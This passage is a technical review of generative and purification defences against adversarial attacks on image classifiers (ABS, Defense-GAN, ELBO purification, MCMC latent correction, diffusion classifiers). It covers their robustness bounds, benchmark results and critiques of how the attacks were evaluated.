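where α is a scale and η a small positive constant. If an input resembles no digit, all the exponentials are tiny compared with η and every class gets a probability of about 10%. An ordinary softmax could be very confident in whichever class fits least badly. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and optimised it until a classifier was 90% confident of a chosen digit. This gave unrecognisable images for an ordinary network and for an adversarially trained one, while ABS made no confident predictions on such inputs. Adding η to ordinary networks didn't fix them, so the likelihoods matter here as well as the formula.

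### A guarantee based on distances

Moving an image by ε in ℓ2 changes its distance from any other image by at most ε. Since ABS scores depend on distances, Schott and colleagues could calculate, for each test image, a perturbation size below which no attack should change the label.

Let $y$ be the true class, $z^*$ its best code for the clean image, and $r$ the distance from the clean image to the reconstruction $G_y(z^*)$. After a perturbation δ of length ε, the code $z^*$ is still available, and its reconstruction is at most $r + \epsilon$ away. A better code can only raise the score, so

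$$\ell_y^*(x+\delta) \geq -\frac{1}{2}\|z^*\|^2 - \frac{(r+\epsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a wrong class $c$, let $d$ be the distance from the clean image to the nearest image that its decoder can produce. The attacker can reduce this to $d - \epsilon$ at best, and the prior penalty can't be less than zero. As long as ε is no larger than $d$,

$$\ell_c^*(x+\delta) \leq -\frac{(d-\epsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

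The label is safe while the lower bound for the true class exceeds the upper bound for the wrong one. They meet when $(d-\epsilon)^2 - (r+\epsilon)^2 = \sigma^2\|z^*\|^2$. The left side factorises into $(d+r)(d-r-2\epsilon)$, which gives

$$\epsilon = \frac{d-r}{2} - \frac{\sigma^2\|z^*\|^2}{2(d+r)}.$$

The guarantee for the image is the smallest of these values over the wrong classes, or zero if that is negative. (The paper's formula appears to lack a square on $d$. The one here follows from the paper's two bounds.) Without the prior term, the value is $(d-r)/2$, which is the margin of a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses reconstructions in place of stored training images.

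In a made-up example, the best reconstruction of a handwritten 4 as a 4 is 3 away from the image, and the nearest reconstruction as a 9 is 4.4 away. The guarantee is 0.7, half the difference, because a perturbation of that size leaves the 4 at most 3.7 away and the 9 at least 3.7 away. At ε = 1.5 the limits are 4.5 and 2.9, so the bounds no longer rule out a mistake. They don't prove that one exists, since a single perturbation may not be able to add the full 1.5 to one distance and subtract it from the other. Any guarantee has a limit, though, because an attacker with a budget of 4.4 can submit the decoder's own 9, and class 4 can then match the score of class 9 only if the decoder for fours can produce the same image.

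The prior term reduces the 0.7 by an amount that depends heavily on σ. If $\|z^*\|^2 = 8$, which is typical for eight dimensions, the reduction is 0.05 for σ = 0.3 and 0.54 for σ = 1.

Schott and colleagues calculate an average guarantee of 0.690 over the MNIST test set, compared with 0.48 for an earlier network by Hein and Andriushchenko with similar clean accuracy. This guarantee is a little weaker than a proof. If the search misses a closer 9, then $d$ is too large and so is the guarantee. The derivation also assumes that the search on the attacked image finds a code at least as good as $z^*$, which random starting points make likely but can't ensure. Schott and colleagues argue that searching a smooth, eight-dimensional space comes very close to the true optimum, and different random seeds changed the average by only about 0.005.

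This argument would not work with the encoder, because a small change to the image could change the encoder's code a lot. An attacker could use this so that the true class might no longer benefit from $z^*$.

### Results on MNIST

Schott and colleagues ran many attacks against each classifier and recorded, for each image, the smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier. The table gives accuracy at three perturbation budgets, with the median size of the smallest perturbation in brackets. In the last column, the budget limits only the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 norm).

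| Classifier | Clean | ℓ2, ε = 1.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% (1.1) | 0% (0.08) | 19% (9) |
| Ordinary network, binarised input | 98.5% | 3% (0.9) | 64% (0.34) | 38% (11) |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% (1.5) | 22% (0.19) | 34% (10) |
| Adversarial training for ℓ∞ | 98.8% | 35% (1.4) | 88% (0.34) | 0% (4) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% (2.3) | 8% (0.23) | 78% (22) |
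| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% (1.3) | 77% (0.44) | 82% (36) |

ABS loses almost no clean accuracy and is far more accurate than the other models under ℓ2 attacks. Part of that lead probably comes from comparing images by distance, since even the nearest-neighbour classifier beats adversarial training under these attacks. The learned decoders add 27 points over nearest neighbour, presumably because they can generate digits closer to the test image than any stored example.

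The 80% figure depends mostly on attacks having failed, because the average guarantee covers less than half of the 1.5 budget. The median successful attack was more than three times as large as the average guarantee.

Plain ABS does badly in ℓ∞ because changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image by 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 in ℓ2, more than five times the ℓ2 budget in the table. Its calculated ℓ∞ guarantee is correspondingly small, with a median of 0.06. GFY, a deep Bayes classifier that relies on an encoder, did only slightly worse under PGD at the same ℓ∞ budget. The models and attacks differ too much for a precise comparison, but plain ABS's 8% accuracy doesn't suggest that searching for codes helps much against ℓ∞ attacks.

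Schott and colleagues also value ABS for the kind of mistakes it makes. The smallest ℓ2 attacks on it often produced digits that looked halfway between two classes, whereas attacks on the adversarially trained network were visible but made little sense as digits. They support this with randomly chosen examples, not a formal human study.

### Binarisation and the choice of threshold

Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Binary ABS uses this by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before the search, with 0.5 as the threshold. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can therefore flip only grey pixels, with values between about 0.2 and 0.8, which lie mostly along the edges of strokes.

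This raises accuracy at ε = 0.3 from 8% to 77%. The same rounding takes an ordinary network from 0% to 64%, so most of Binary ABS's robustness in ℓ∞ seems to come from a preprocessing step that has nothing to do with generative models. (Binary ABS also multiplies each class's score by a constant between 0.96 and 1.06. Schott and colleagues learned these constants from labelled data to improve clean accuracy, and the constants do not change at test time.)

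Rounding lowers accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 80% to 39%. A grey pixel at 0.45 needs to change by only 0.05 to reach the threshold, and rounding then turns this into a change from black to white. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 1.5 could include 900 changes of 0.05, more than the number of pixels in an MNIST image. Few pixels are that close to the threshold, but the attacker can start with the closest ones.

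At ε = 0.3, adversarial training still beats Binary ABS by 88% to 77%. However, the adversarially trained network was trained against attacks of exactly this size, and its accuracy collapses just beyond it, falling to 50% at 0.34. Binary ABS doesn't fall to 50% until 0.44. Schott and colleagues point out that a threshold of 0.35 would have strongly favoured their model. These 50% points, the median perturbation sizes, are a fairer summary here, although they can't rise much further for any classifier, because at 0.5 an attacker can make the whole image the same grey.

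The adversarially trained network also looks less impressive by its median of 0.34, which is no better than that of the ordinary network with rounded input. When the attacker may change any 12 pixels completely, the adversarially trained network labels no images correctly, which is worse than the ordinary network does without a defence.

### Attacking a classifier that searches

Schott and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation might give ABS an unfair advantage. The attacks on the comparison networks could use exact gradients, but the researchers write that the structure of ABS prevents computing them. They instead estimated each gradient numerically by slightly changing each of the 784 pixels in turn, classifying the image again each time and recording the difference. Every classification involves ten searches. They then used the estimates in the usual attacks.

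In ℓ∞, these attacks reduced the accuracy of ABS the most. PGD with estimated gradients left 13% accuracy at ε = 0.3, while adversarial examples transferred from other networks left 73%. An evaluation that used only transferred examples would have made ABS look like a fairly strong ℓ∞ defence. The attacks differed less in ℓ2, where the two strongest, the boundary attack and DeepFool (which steps towards an estimate of the decision boundary), each left 83%. The boundary attack had a larger effect on the adversarially trained network, cutting its ℓ2 accuracy to 37%, whereas PGD with exact gradients left 88%.

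They also designed an attack specifically for ABS, called Latent Descent. It finds the most likely wrong class using the encoders, which ABS otherwise needs only for training. It then moves the image 1% of the way towards that class's reconstruction, and repeats these steps until the label changes. Two binary searches then shrink the perturbation as far as possible. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, ABS kept 85% accuracy against Latent Descent, slightly more than against the best general attacks, and Binary ABS kept 97%.

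The missing gradients are less of an obstacle than they seem. At the best code, a small change in $z$ has no first-order effect on the score, so an attacker can treat the code as fixed and differentiate only with respect to the image:

$$\nabla_x \ell_c^*(x) = \frac{G_c(z_c^*) - x}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \nabla_x\left[\ell_c^*(x) - \ell_y^*(x)\right] = \frac{G_c(z_c^*) - G_y(z_y^*)}{\sigma^2}.$$

This does not require differentiating through the 50 Adam steps. The most effective direction is the difference between the wrong-class reconstruction and the true-class one, both of which the classifier has already computed. The formula is only approximate if the search has not converged, and the direction jumps whenever a different code becomes the best. In *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022) argue that an attacker always has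 a usable gradient against their own search-based classifier, because the image appears directly in the distance being compared.

Latent Descent follows only part of this direction, since it moves towards the wrong reconstruction without trying to move away from the right one. It follows even that part only approximately, because its codes come from the encoders. In the example of the 4 and the 9, if the two reconstructions are held fixed and lie at right angles as seen from the image, moving along the difference between them reaches the decision boundary after 0.97, while Latent Descent needs 1.18. That may be why the tailored attack did no better than the general ones. A version of PGD that repeated the search at every step and used the exact formula would be an obvious improvement, and would need far less computation than 784 extra classifications per gradient. Schott and colleagues describe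 no such attack. If their numerical estimates were accurate, it might not lower the accuracies by much, but it would remove one reason to doubt them.

### Beyond digits

ABS reached only 54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a preliminary experiment. Schott and colleagues write that training one VAE per class doesn't scale well to more classes or more complex images, and they suggest using better generative models, such as flow-based ones. Better likelihoods alone probably wouldn't be enough because, as Fetaya and colleagues observed, the label accounts for so little of a photograph's likelihood.

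Another problem is that a decoder may draw images outside its class. Wang and colleagues had already seen this on MNIST, where a generator for eights could produce something close to a 5. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a Berkeley thesis by the first author on the ABS extension E-ABS, calls these out-of-domain reconstructions and presents a way to suppress them. That method, together with other changes, extended robust generative classification from simple digits to structured colour images. Out-of-domain reconstructions hurt robustness as well as clean accuracy. As the decoder for nines gets better at drawing fours, $d$ shrinks, and so does $(d-r)/2$.

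Alirezaei and Tasdizen avoid training a model for every class by using one GAN that takes the label as an input. The search still has to run for every class, with ten random starts of 200 steps each, so classifying one digit image takes 20,000 gradient steps. *Robust 3D-aware Object Classification via Discriminative Render-and-Compare* (2023) reports the same difficulty with classifiers that search for an object's 3D pose, which need much more computation than feedforward networks because they search over every class.

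The GAN-based classifier labelled 97.50% of clean MNIST digits correctly. Under PGD attacks computed on a substitute network, its accuracy was 95.76% at ε = 0.3 and 94.94% at ε = 0.4. This is weak evidence of robustness, because transferred attacks were also a poor test of ABS. Accuracy fell by less than one point between the two budgets, even though a budget of 0.4 is nearly enough to turn a digit grey, which suggests that the attack was far from the worst case. Alirezaei and Tasdizen claim only that the classifier improves on ordinarily trained networks when attackers have full access to the model.

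The Berkeley thesis also found that the measure of similarity is critical on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and proposes a metric that improves generative classifiers there. Pixel distance is a poor measure for photographs because a difference in background can outweigh a difference in object. But replacing it with distances between a neural network's features would undermine the ABS guarantee, because a small change to the pixels can move the features a long way. The search could also go wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that an optimiser can exploit a learned similarity measure by finding images that score as close matches but look nothing like the input.

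## Projecting an input onto a generative model before classifying it

ABS scores each class by how closely that class's decoder can reproduce the image. Several other defences run a similar search but pass the reconstruction, or the latent code behind it, to a separate classifier. They need only one search for all the classes, and the defender can often keep an existing classifier. But that classifier is an ordinary discriminative one, so robustness depends on whether the search has removed the adversarial perturbation.

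### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained one GAN on clean images of every class. For a new image $x$, their defence looks for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

by running 200 gradient steps from each of ten random codes. The classifier then labels $G(z^*)$. Because the generator learned only from clean images, it should reproduce the digit without the adversarial noise.

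More search steps improve accuracy on clean images, but under attack accuracy eventually falls, because a long enough search finds codes that reproduce some of the noise. Larger perturbations (higher ε) reduce accuracy much more on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, than on the digits of MNIST. With FGSM examples computed on a substitute network, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 93.1% on MNIST and from 88.4% to 51.3% on Fashion-MNIST.

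Those attacks were static. Samangouei and colleagues also ran attacks with full access to the classifier and the defence, and the defence appeared to do even better. One MNIST classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3, compared with 91% to 93% when the FGSM examples came from substitute networks. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, so this reversal suggests that the gradients were useless, not that the defence was robust. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to the difficulty of differentiating through 200 steps.

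### Attacking from inside the latent space

Athalye and colleagues found images that the generator can produce exactly, that lie close to a real digit, and that the classifier still mislabels. A perfect search would return these images unchanged, but the real search changes them slightly, so the team used BPDA instead, which succeeded only 45% of the time on MNIST. Alirezaei and Tasdizen later reported that BPDA lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 59 points.

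Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, made the latent-space attack work. They look for a code that solves

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(C\left(G(z)+\sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right), y\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z)-x\|_2}{784} \leq 0.0051,$$

where $C$ is the classifier, τ is random noise, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as a wrong label overtakes the true label $y$. The noise imitates the inaccuracy of the defence's search. Averaging over 100 draws at each step favours images whose close neighbours are also misclassified, so the attack still works when the search returns one of those neighbours. The attacker never has to differentiate through the search.

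This reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% when the search used 20,000 steps, the setting Athalye and colleagues had chosen. With the original 200 steps, the reconstructions vary more from run to run and the attack needed more noise, but accuracy still fell to 5%. However, the budget was large, because the formula divides the ℓ2 distance by the number of pixels. A budget of 0.0051 therefore allows a total change of about 4.0, while changes of 2.3 or less were enough to fool ABS on half of its digits.

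Jalal and colleagues also describe a more general attack on pairs of codes. Suppose the defence rejects any image further than η from its reconstruction. If two accepted images are at most ε apart, their reconstructions are at most $2\eta + \epsilon$ apart. An attack that searches all pairs of generated images within that distance therefore covers every possible change of label under the defence, including those caused by a poor search for the reconstruction. On photographs of faces, a gender classifier gave different labels to the two images in 57% of the pairs that met the distance limit. None of these images changed the label when passed through the complete defence, and Jalal and colleagues again attribute this to the defence's imperfect search.

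They then used such pairs for adversarial training on MNIST. The resulting network kept 96.3% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 and 95.2% at a budget of 2.5. The best earlier method that they tested kept 91.9% at a budget of 1.5. But they tested their network only with PGD, which had badly overestimated the ℓ2 robustness of the adversarially trained network that Schott and colleagues examined.

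### Moving the image towards a higher ELBO

*Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the encoder and adjusts the image. The model is a VAE with a small classification head that predicts the label from the latent code. Training maximises the ELBO plus eight times the log-probability of the correct label, so the same code is used to reconstruct the image and predict its class. All the weights stay fixed after training.

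At test time the defence adds a correction $u$ to the submitted image $x'$ and maximises the ELBO of the corrected image,

$$F(x'+u) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x'+u)}\left[\log p(x'+u|z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x'+u)\,\|\,p(z)\right),$$

with no label involved. Each step is

$$u^{t+1} = \Pi\left(u^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_u F(x'+u^t)\right)\right),$$

where Π clips the correction to its limit and keeps the pixels in range. This is PGD with the ELBO in place of the classification loss, run by the defender. On colour images it takes 32 steps within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it takes 96 steps within 50/255. Both limits equal the attacker's budget. The defence repeats the process from 16 random corrections and keeps the one with the best score, which makes classification roughly a hundred times slower.

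Yang and colleagues motivate the method with a guarantee for an idealised version. Suppose people would still recognise an image after any change of size up to τ, and the VAE reconstructs the clean image with error κ. If the attack and the correction are each at most $(\tau-\kappa)/2$, and the corrected image also has a reconstruction error of at most κ, then the attack, correction and reconstruction together change the clean image by at most τ. A person would therefore give the reconstruction the original label. The classification head will also give that label if it always labels a code the way a person would label the decoded image.

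The experiments use larger attacks than this guarantee covers. The paper cites 85/255 as a change that people tolerate on MNIST. With that value for τ, even a perfect VAE would be guaranteed safe only up to 42.5/255, and the attacks used 50/255. An error of 85/255 in a single pixel of the reconstruction would remove the guarantee entirely. Training also doesn't ensure that the head and the decoder always agree.

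### Accuracy by dataset

The table shows accuracy at the budgets above. The static attack is AutoAttack in ℓ∞, which left all of these models with accuracy below 0.4% without purification. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and the CelebA task is to label the gender of faces.

| Dataset | Clean, no purification | Clean, purified | Static attack, purified | BPDA, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
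| MNIST | 99.3% | 99.2% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3% | 84.8% | 71.5% | 60.2% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 86.3% | 73.5% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 85.1% | 63.2% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.4% | 43.0% | 26.1% | 16.9% |
| CelebA, 64 × 64 | 97.9% | 95.4% | 90.3% | 73.8% |
| CelebA, 128 × 128 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 93.9% | 74.0% |

Clean accuracy falls very little on MNIST but severely on CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop on CIFAR-100 to its small number of training images per class, 500 compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. They suggest that raising the ELBO of an already clean image may overfit it, and that the correction may change abruptly between similar images.

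Whether purifying every input is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. On CIFAR-10, it lowers accuracy on clean images by 9.7 points and raises accuracy on attacked ones by about 57, so it improves overall accuracy once more than about one input in seven is an attack. On CIFAR-100, nearly two in three inputs would have to be attacks. Yang and colleagues propose purifying an input only when a detector suspects an attack, for example because purification greatly changes the reconstruction. An adaptive attacker would then try to fool the detector too.

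How the model is trained seems to matter more than the test-time objective. A small network with an ordinary autoencoder kept only 0.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA. The VAE version, which differs mainly in sampling its codes during training, kept 43.0% when purification minimised only the reconstruction error and 47.4% when it used the full ELBO. On SVHN, minimising only the reconstruction error kept 66.7% accuracy under BPDA, slightly more than using the full ELBO, and preserved 4.4 points more clean accuracy.

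### Why BPDA may flatter this defence

PixelDefend, an earlier defence, also searched for a more likely image close to the input, and the BPDA attack cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%. The new method's 57% accuracy could mean that it is a much better defence than PixelDefend, or that BPDA is a worse attack on it than on PixelDefend.

The BPDA attack may be unreliable here. Yang and colleagues note that an ideal purifier would correct a perturbation δ by adding −δ. The purified image would then not depend on δ, so its derivative with respect to δ would be zero. BPDA approximates this derivative as the identity, which becomes less accurate as purification improves.

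As a made-up example, suppose a classifier's score has a slope of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and purification cancels every change in the first direction. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, BPDA follows the classifier's gradient, so its perturbation is almost entirely in the first direction and moves the final score by only 0.05. An attack using the exact gradient would perturb the input only in the second direction and move the score by 0.5.

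Yang and colleagues don't report an attack that differentiates through all 32 steps. Wesego and Rooshenas broke CLIPure with this kind of attack, so the figures in the last column of the table may be far too high.

The other adaptive test, a multi-objective attack, adds the ELBO to the attacker's loss. The attacked image then already has a high ELBO, so purification should change it less. This attack was weaker than BPDA, although its perturbations looked more like meaningful changes to the image.

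Under the decision-based attack RayS at 8/255, purification raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 18.0% to 71.5%. Accuracy with purification was still 70.7% when the size of the perturbation was unlimited. An unlimited attacker could submit a photograph of another class, so RayS must have missed perturbations that change the prediction, perhaps because the random starting corrections make the predicted label fluctuate. The result at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

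Purification added little to an adversarially trained network. The network's accuracy was 61.1% under PGD without purification and 60.5% under BPDA with purification.

For larger budgets there is only a static result. The small CIFAR-10 network kept 57.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 44.9% at 16/255. The second figure looks optimistic because it is well above the 26.6% that the best adversarially trained network kept at that budget in the comparison by Addepalli and colleagues. On MNIST, purifying images after larger attacks could turn them into different digits, because the correction can be as large as the attack and the two can add up.

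### Correcting the latent code with MCMC

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, leave the attacked image alone and correct its code. They suspect that an attack makes the encoder output a code that explains the image badly. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from a distribution through a long series of random steps that favour its more probable regions. Starting from the encoder's code, their defence samples from

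$$p(z|x') \propto p(x'|z)\,p(z).$$

Kuzina and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the code a random push, follows the gradient of the log-probability for 20 small steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position. On MNIST the defence repeats this 500 times for each digit. It ends with a random sample, whereas a search would look for the single best code. They consider this an advantage because the decoder was also trained on random samples.

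Their theorem bounds the distance between the corrected code's distribution and the encoder's distribution for the clean image. The bound has three terms: the error from stopping the sampling early, the encoder's ordinary error, and a term that shrinks as the attack gets smaller. The last term holds only in the limit of very small perturbations, so the bound doesn't guarantee anything at a particular ε.

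To test classification, they trained a linear classifier on the encoder's codes and attacked it with PGD, using 50 images per dataset and ten attacks on each. Coloured MNIST consists of digits in seven colours. Each table cell gives accuracy before and after adding MCMC.

| Task | No attack | ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% → 76% | 8% → 25% | 5% → 19% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78% → 56% | 0% → 14% | 1% → 13% |
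| Coloured MNIST, digit | 100% → 42% | 4% → 16% | 2% → 11% |
| Coloured MNIST, colour | 100% → 100% | 6% → 68% | 6% → 62% |

On unattacked inputs, reconstructions improve but digit classification gets much worse, so the abstract's claim that performance does not decrease is true only of the reconstructions. The linear classifier was trained on the encoder's codes and may not suit the corrected ones, so retraining it on corrected codes might recover some accuracy. Colour is preserved much better than digit identity, perhaps because a wrong colour causes reconstruction error at every pixel in the digit.

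These attacks were static. Kuzina and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the decoder, which the correction needs. In a separate test, they gave the attacker access to the MCMC procedure, with radii up to 1. The reconstructions of the clean and attacked images stayed about as similar as the images themselves, so they judged the attack unsuccessful. At larger radii, the attacker redrew the digit instead of adding noise, turning a 4 into a 0 or a 9.

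That is encouraging, but the test didn't measure classification accuracy. The attacker also ran a fresh random chain after each update, and the paper mentions no averaging over chains. Kuzina and colleagues say this randomness makes the attack harder to learn, which is the problem EoT addresses.

The correction took about 0.05 seconds per MNIST digit, roughly 500 times as long as the encoder alone. With a much larger VAE for faces, 500 rounds took 32 seconds per image. Most of the benefit on digits came within the first 100 rounds.

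### Keeping coarse codes and replacing fine ones

Some generators build an image from a sequence of latent codes, in which early codes tend to control the overall structure and later ones the details. Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, use such generators without any further training. They encode the image into $N$ codes $z_i^{\mathrm{e}}$, draw random codes $z_i^{\mathrm{s}}$ from the generator's prior, and mix the two:

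$$z_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,z_i^{\mathrm{e}} + \alpha_i\,z_i^{\mathrm{s}}.$$

The generator turns the mixed codes into an image, which an ordinary classifier then labels. In the simplest version, $\alpha_i = (i+1)/N$, with $i$ running from 0 to $N-1$. With 24 codes, the first is about 4% random and the last is entirely random.

The factor $1-\alpha_i$ shrinks everything the encoder put into a code, whether it describes the class or comes from the attack, so mixing can't separate the two within one code. It helps only when the class depends mainly on some codes and the attack affects mainly others. Replacing more codes gives the attacker fewer ways to influence the result but also discards more information about the class.

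The number of codes that need to be preserved depends on the labels. Serez and colleagues used an optimiser to choose the mixing weights, and it largely preserved three of the 18 codes for gender and six of 16 for four types of car. The preserved codes were not simply the earliest ones. Combining the preserved codes from one face with the remaining codes from another kept the gender of the first. The purified face can look like a different person, which is acceptable for classifying gender but not for recognising people. In a test with 100 identities, the relevant information was spread over many of the 24 codes, and the best weights rose gradually from coarse to fine codes. For identities and cars, Serez and colleagues capped the random share at 70% because higher values badly reduced clean accuracy.

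They argue that an attacker limited to imperceptible changes will struggle to alter the coarse codes. Kuzina and colleagues' experiments suggest that keeping only these codes doesn't necessarily remove the attack. They attacked the top ten codes of NVAE, the type of VAE that Serez and colleagues used for identities, and a change of 0.05 per pixel to a photograph of a face was enough to alter its reconstruction noticeably.

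The evaluation is adaptive. This defence is easier to attack properly than the others in this section because it involves no search at test time, so gradients pass directly through the encoder, the mixing and the generator. Serez and colleagues averaged these gradients over up to 32 random draws and used DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack to find the smallest ℓ2 change that fooled the classifier on each of 100 images. They report the share of images fooled at each ℓ2 budget, which by construction cannot fall as the budget grows.

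ND-VAE, a purifier that needs separate training on attacked images for each dataset, generally did best on identities and cars, with the training-free method not far behind. On gender, adversarial training did very well against both attacks but failed under AutoAttack. With only 100 images, small differences between the methods could be due to chance. The training-free method also had a slight advantage, because Serez and colleagues used its results against the attacks they report to choose its mixing weights and whether to blur the image or add noise first.

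## Diffusion classifiers that optimise the input before classifying

Most of the purifiers described so far pass their output to an ordinary classifier, which any remaining trace of the attack can still fool. A diffusion model can also act as the classifier. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) built the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), which purifies each input before classifying it this way. On CIFAR-10, RDC scored higher under attack than the best adversarially trained network tested, but the attack used approximate gradients.

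### From denoiser to classifier

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes an image $x$, picks a noise level $t$ and mixes the image with Gaussian noise, written ξ here because ε is the attacker's budget:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sigma_t\,\xi.$$

A network $\xi_\theta(x_t,t,y)$ receives the noisy image, the noise level and the label, and predicts the noise. The diffusion loss is its weighted squared error, averaged over noise levels and draws:

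$$L_y(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi,t}\left[w_t\,\|\xi_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\xi\|_2^2\right].$$

Up to a small constant, $-L_y(x)$ is an ELBO on $\log p(x|y)$. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y|x) = \frac{\exp(-L_y(x))}{\sum_k \exp(-L_k(x))}.$$

Chen and colleagues derive this formula for the case where the bound equals the log-likelihood for every class. It also holds if the bound falls short by the same amount for every class, because that amount cancels out.

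The noise error is also a distance between images. Removing the predicted noise from $x_t$ and rescaling gives the model's guess at the clean image, $\hat{x}_y$, and a line of algebra shows that

$$\|\xi_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\xi\|_2^2 = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\|x-\hat{x}_y\|_2^2.$$

The classifier adds noise to the image, restores it under each label in turn, and chooses the label whose restorations are closest to the original. ABS also compares the image with a reconstruction for each class, but it must first search for a latent code. The diffusion classifier doesn't need this search because the noisy image already contains information about what to reconstruct.

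Running the network for every label at every noise level takes 9.76 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.01 seconds for an ordinary classifier. To save time, Chen and colleagues changed the last layer to output predictions for all ten labels at once, and trained this network to copy the original one. RDC then takes 1.43 seconds per image. An earlier attempt to train the new network with an ordinary classification loss labelled 82.48% of clean test images correctly but none under attack, so the formula alone doesn't provide robustness without learning to denoise.

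A good generative model isn't enough for robustness. SBGC, an earlier classifier, also applies Bayes' rule to a diffusion-type model but computes $\log p(x|y)$ by integration. Its clean accuracy was 95.04%, but it misclassified every attacked image. Robustness may depend on averaging the error over many noise levels. When Chen and colleagues used fewer levels, clean accuracy hardly changed but robust accuracy fell significantly.

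### Moving the input

Under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, the diffusion classifier alone keeps 35.94% accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that its diffusion loss on attacked images was much larger than that of an ideal model, a sign that it estimates likelihoods poorly there. RDC therefore starts by moving the image to reduce the loss:

$$\min_{\hat{x}} L_{\varnothing}(\hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \leq \eta.$$

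$L_{\varnothing}$ is the unconditional diffusion loss, computed without a label. RDC takes five gradient steps with momentum, estimating the loss at one random noise level each time and keeping every pixel within η = 8/255 of its submitted value, then classifies the optimised image. The model's parameters stay fixed, so RDC does not finetune in the sense that deep CAMA does, and optimising one image can't affect how it classifies the next.

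The reasoning behind the step is that an attacked image usually lies close to a real image of its true class, so raising $p(x)$ will probably raise $p(x|y)$ for the true label. This can go wrong. For an exact model,

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = \sum_y p(y|x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x|y),$$

which has the same form as the gradient in deep CAMA's finetuning and can reinforce a wrong label in the same way. The random noise levels may soften this, since under heavy noise the model is less sure of the class and the gradient is more of a mixture.

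### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues ran their evaluation on 512 test images, using AutoAttack at the usual perturbation limits and StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The training data for the adversarially trained networks in the table included images generated by a diffusion model.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
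| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Optimised input, ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |
| Adversarial training for ℓ∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial training for ℓ2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |

Optimising the input lowers clean accuracy by 3.7 points and raises accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack by almost 40 points. But the two rows use different networks, because RDC uses the faster copy. When both use the original network, clean accuracy falls from 93.55% to 88.18% and robust accuracy rises from 35.94% to 80.07%.

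StAdv did not lower the diffusion classifier's accuracy. The same classifier loses most of its accuracy to small pixel changes, so the attack may have worked badly on this classifier, and the result may not show robustness.

Much of the benefit comes from using one random noise level per step. When the defence averaged over all the levels, the robust accuracy of the version with an ordinary classifier fell from 71.68% to 2.34%, although both procedures minimise the same loss on average. Chen and colleagues argue that the random steps smooth the classifier's decision surface and that the extra robustness isn't caused by noisy gradients misleading the attack. RDC depends much less on the randomness. With the original network, averaging over all levels lowers its robust accuracy from 80.07% to 73.24% and raises its clean accuracy to 93.16%, nearly what it was without optimisation. This result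 is better evidence for the method than the headline result, although it comes from the same approximate attack.

### Why robustness rises and then falls with η

In an ablation on the first 100 test images, robust accuracy rose and then fell as η increased. If η is small, the optimiser can't move the image out of the region where the attack put it. Undoing a change of 8/255 takes an equal correction, so it makes sense that a limit equal to the attacker's budget works well. If η is too large, the optimiser can move the image past its original position and into another class.

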